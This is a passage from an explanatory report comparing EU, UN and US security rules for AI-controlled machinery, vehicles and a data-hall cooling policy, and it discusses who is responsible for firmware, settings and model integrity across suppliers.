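In the European Union, most of the legal duties fall on the companies that sell products, and many of them have not started yet.

Article 15 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. According to an explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*, providers of these systems should also take the underlying computer infrastructure into account "as appropriate". That wording is broad enough to include firmware, settings and update channels, but it leaves providers to judge how far to go.

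The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment available on EUR-Lex, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

The amendment also makes it less likely that the hall's policy counts as high-risk. AI used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so a policy that saves cooling energy would probably fall outside Article 15 in most halls, even though an attacker could use it to ruin the servers. The boundary isn't entirely clear, because the Act's general definition of a safety component also mentions danger to property.

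Systems on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. If developers retrain a policy every few months, the exemption will depend largely on whether new weights count as a significant design change.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products with digital elements, so it is the law that most naturally covers firmware security. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The main obligations, which cover design, development and maintenance, apply from 11 December 2027, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*.

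The case for ordinary security practice is partly written into EU law. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets the act's security requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided the manufacturer shows that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The law firm Hannes Snellman lists Article 12 as applying from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's first high-risk duties begin.

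Accuracy and robustness remain separate requirements, but robustness is hard to separate from cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that both require resilience against disruptions to performance. The projected lane markings could reasonably fall under either requirement.

The Machinery Regulation, which covers machines including industrial robots, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must also record evidence of interventions in its software or changes to its configuration. This recording requirement addresses settings more directly than Article 15 does, and the record would help an investigator find an altered calibration.

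The Digital Omnibus moved the detailed AI requirements for machinery out of the AI Act. The European Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, for up to 18 months, a new robot may have to meet the general rules on corruption without any detailed rules for its learned policy. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

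UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to run a certified system for managing cybersecurity, including risks from suppliers, and UN Regulation 156 requires one for managing software updates. The EU has applied both to all new cars since July 2024. Regulation 156 defines software as digital data and instructions, which seems broad enough to include a model's weights.

These regulations come closest to covering all the layers, because one manufacturer is responsible for the whole vehicle. But they mainly cover how the manufacturer manages risks and updates, and a good process does not guarantee that a particular policy drives safely. They also rely on the manufacturer, which has the most access to the vehicle and was the party Ruter was worried about when it tested its buses in Oslo.

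Unlike all of these, the US zero-trust guidance is voluntary and addresses operators. It covers firmware, control logic, settings and safety systems in some detail. An operator could easily apply its advice on control logic to model files, but the guidance does not suggest doing so.

| Rule | Who must act | Firmware | Settings | Model | Limits outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | As appropriate | Those that belong to the AI system | Yes | If the provider supplies them |
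| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of each product | Yes | Default settings, but not an operator's later choices | If it is part of the product | If they are part of the product |
| Machinery Regulation | Machine manufacturer | If safety-critical | If safety-critical | General rules now, AI requirements by August 2028 | Yes |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Vehicle manufacturer | Yes | Yes | As vehicle software | Yes |
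| US zero-trust guidance | Operator, voluntarily | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |

### Gaps between suppliers

Unlike a car, which has one manufacturer, the hall has several suppliers. One company makes the probes, another makes the server, a third trains the policy, and an installer writes the settings files. Suppose the installer raises the upper scaling bound from 40 to 60°C by mistake, or an intruder does it with the installer's password. The probes are secure, the server has every update, and the policy is exactly what its developer signed. The fans would still slow down when they should speed up, even if each manufacturer had met all its duties under the Cyber Resilience Act.

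The AI Act addresses this problem most directly, but only for high-risk systems. Its amended Article 25 (on EUR-Lex) requires a provider to make a written agreement with whoever supplies its models, components, tools or services. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine.

Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. This sensibly protects volunteers, but ROS 2 and the U-Boot bootloader are both open source, so a robot manufacturer that builds on them has to find and manage their weaknesses itself or pay someone else to.

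Responsibility also moves when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system, because that company becomes its provider. This could happen to an operator that retrains a policy on its own data. The original provider must then share technical documents, explain known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. If it did, the operator could be responsible for a network it knows little about.

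Everyone else has to rely on contracts. CISA and its partners compare the situation to cloud computing, where the customer and the provider each secure part of the system. They advise operators to agree on roles with the AI developer, equipment supplier and installer. They also recommend contracts that require vendors to disclose what AI their products contain and where it runs, to warn the operator if they discover that the AI can take inappropriate actions, and to let the operator turn it off.

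A good contract for the hall would make one company responsible for the whole release, including the network, its preprocessing program and its scaling bounds, and someone else responsible for the fan limits and the cut-out. The contract also needs to name who tests the combination when one part changes. For example, if the probe manufacturer sends out new firmware that rounds temperatures differently, the named tester has to run the policy with the new readings before it controls the fans again.
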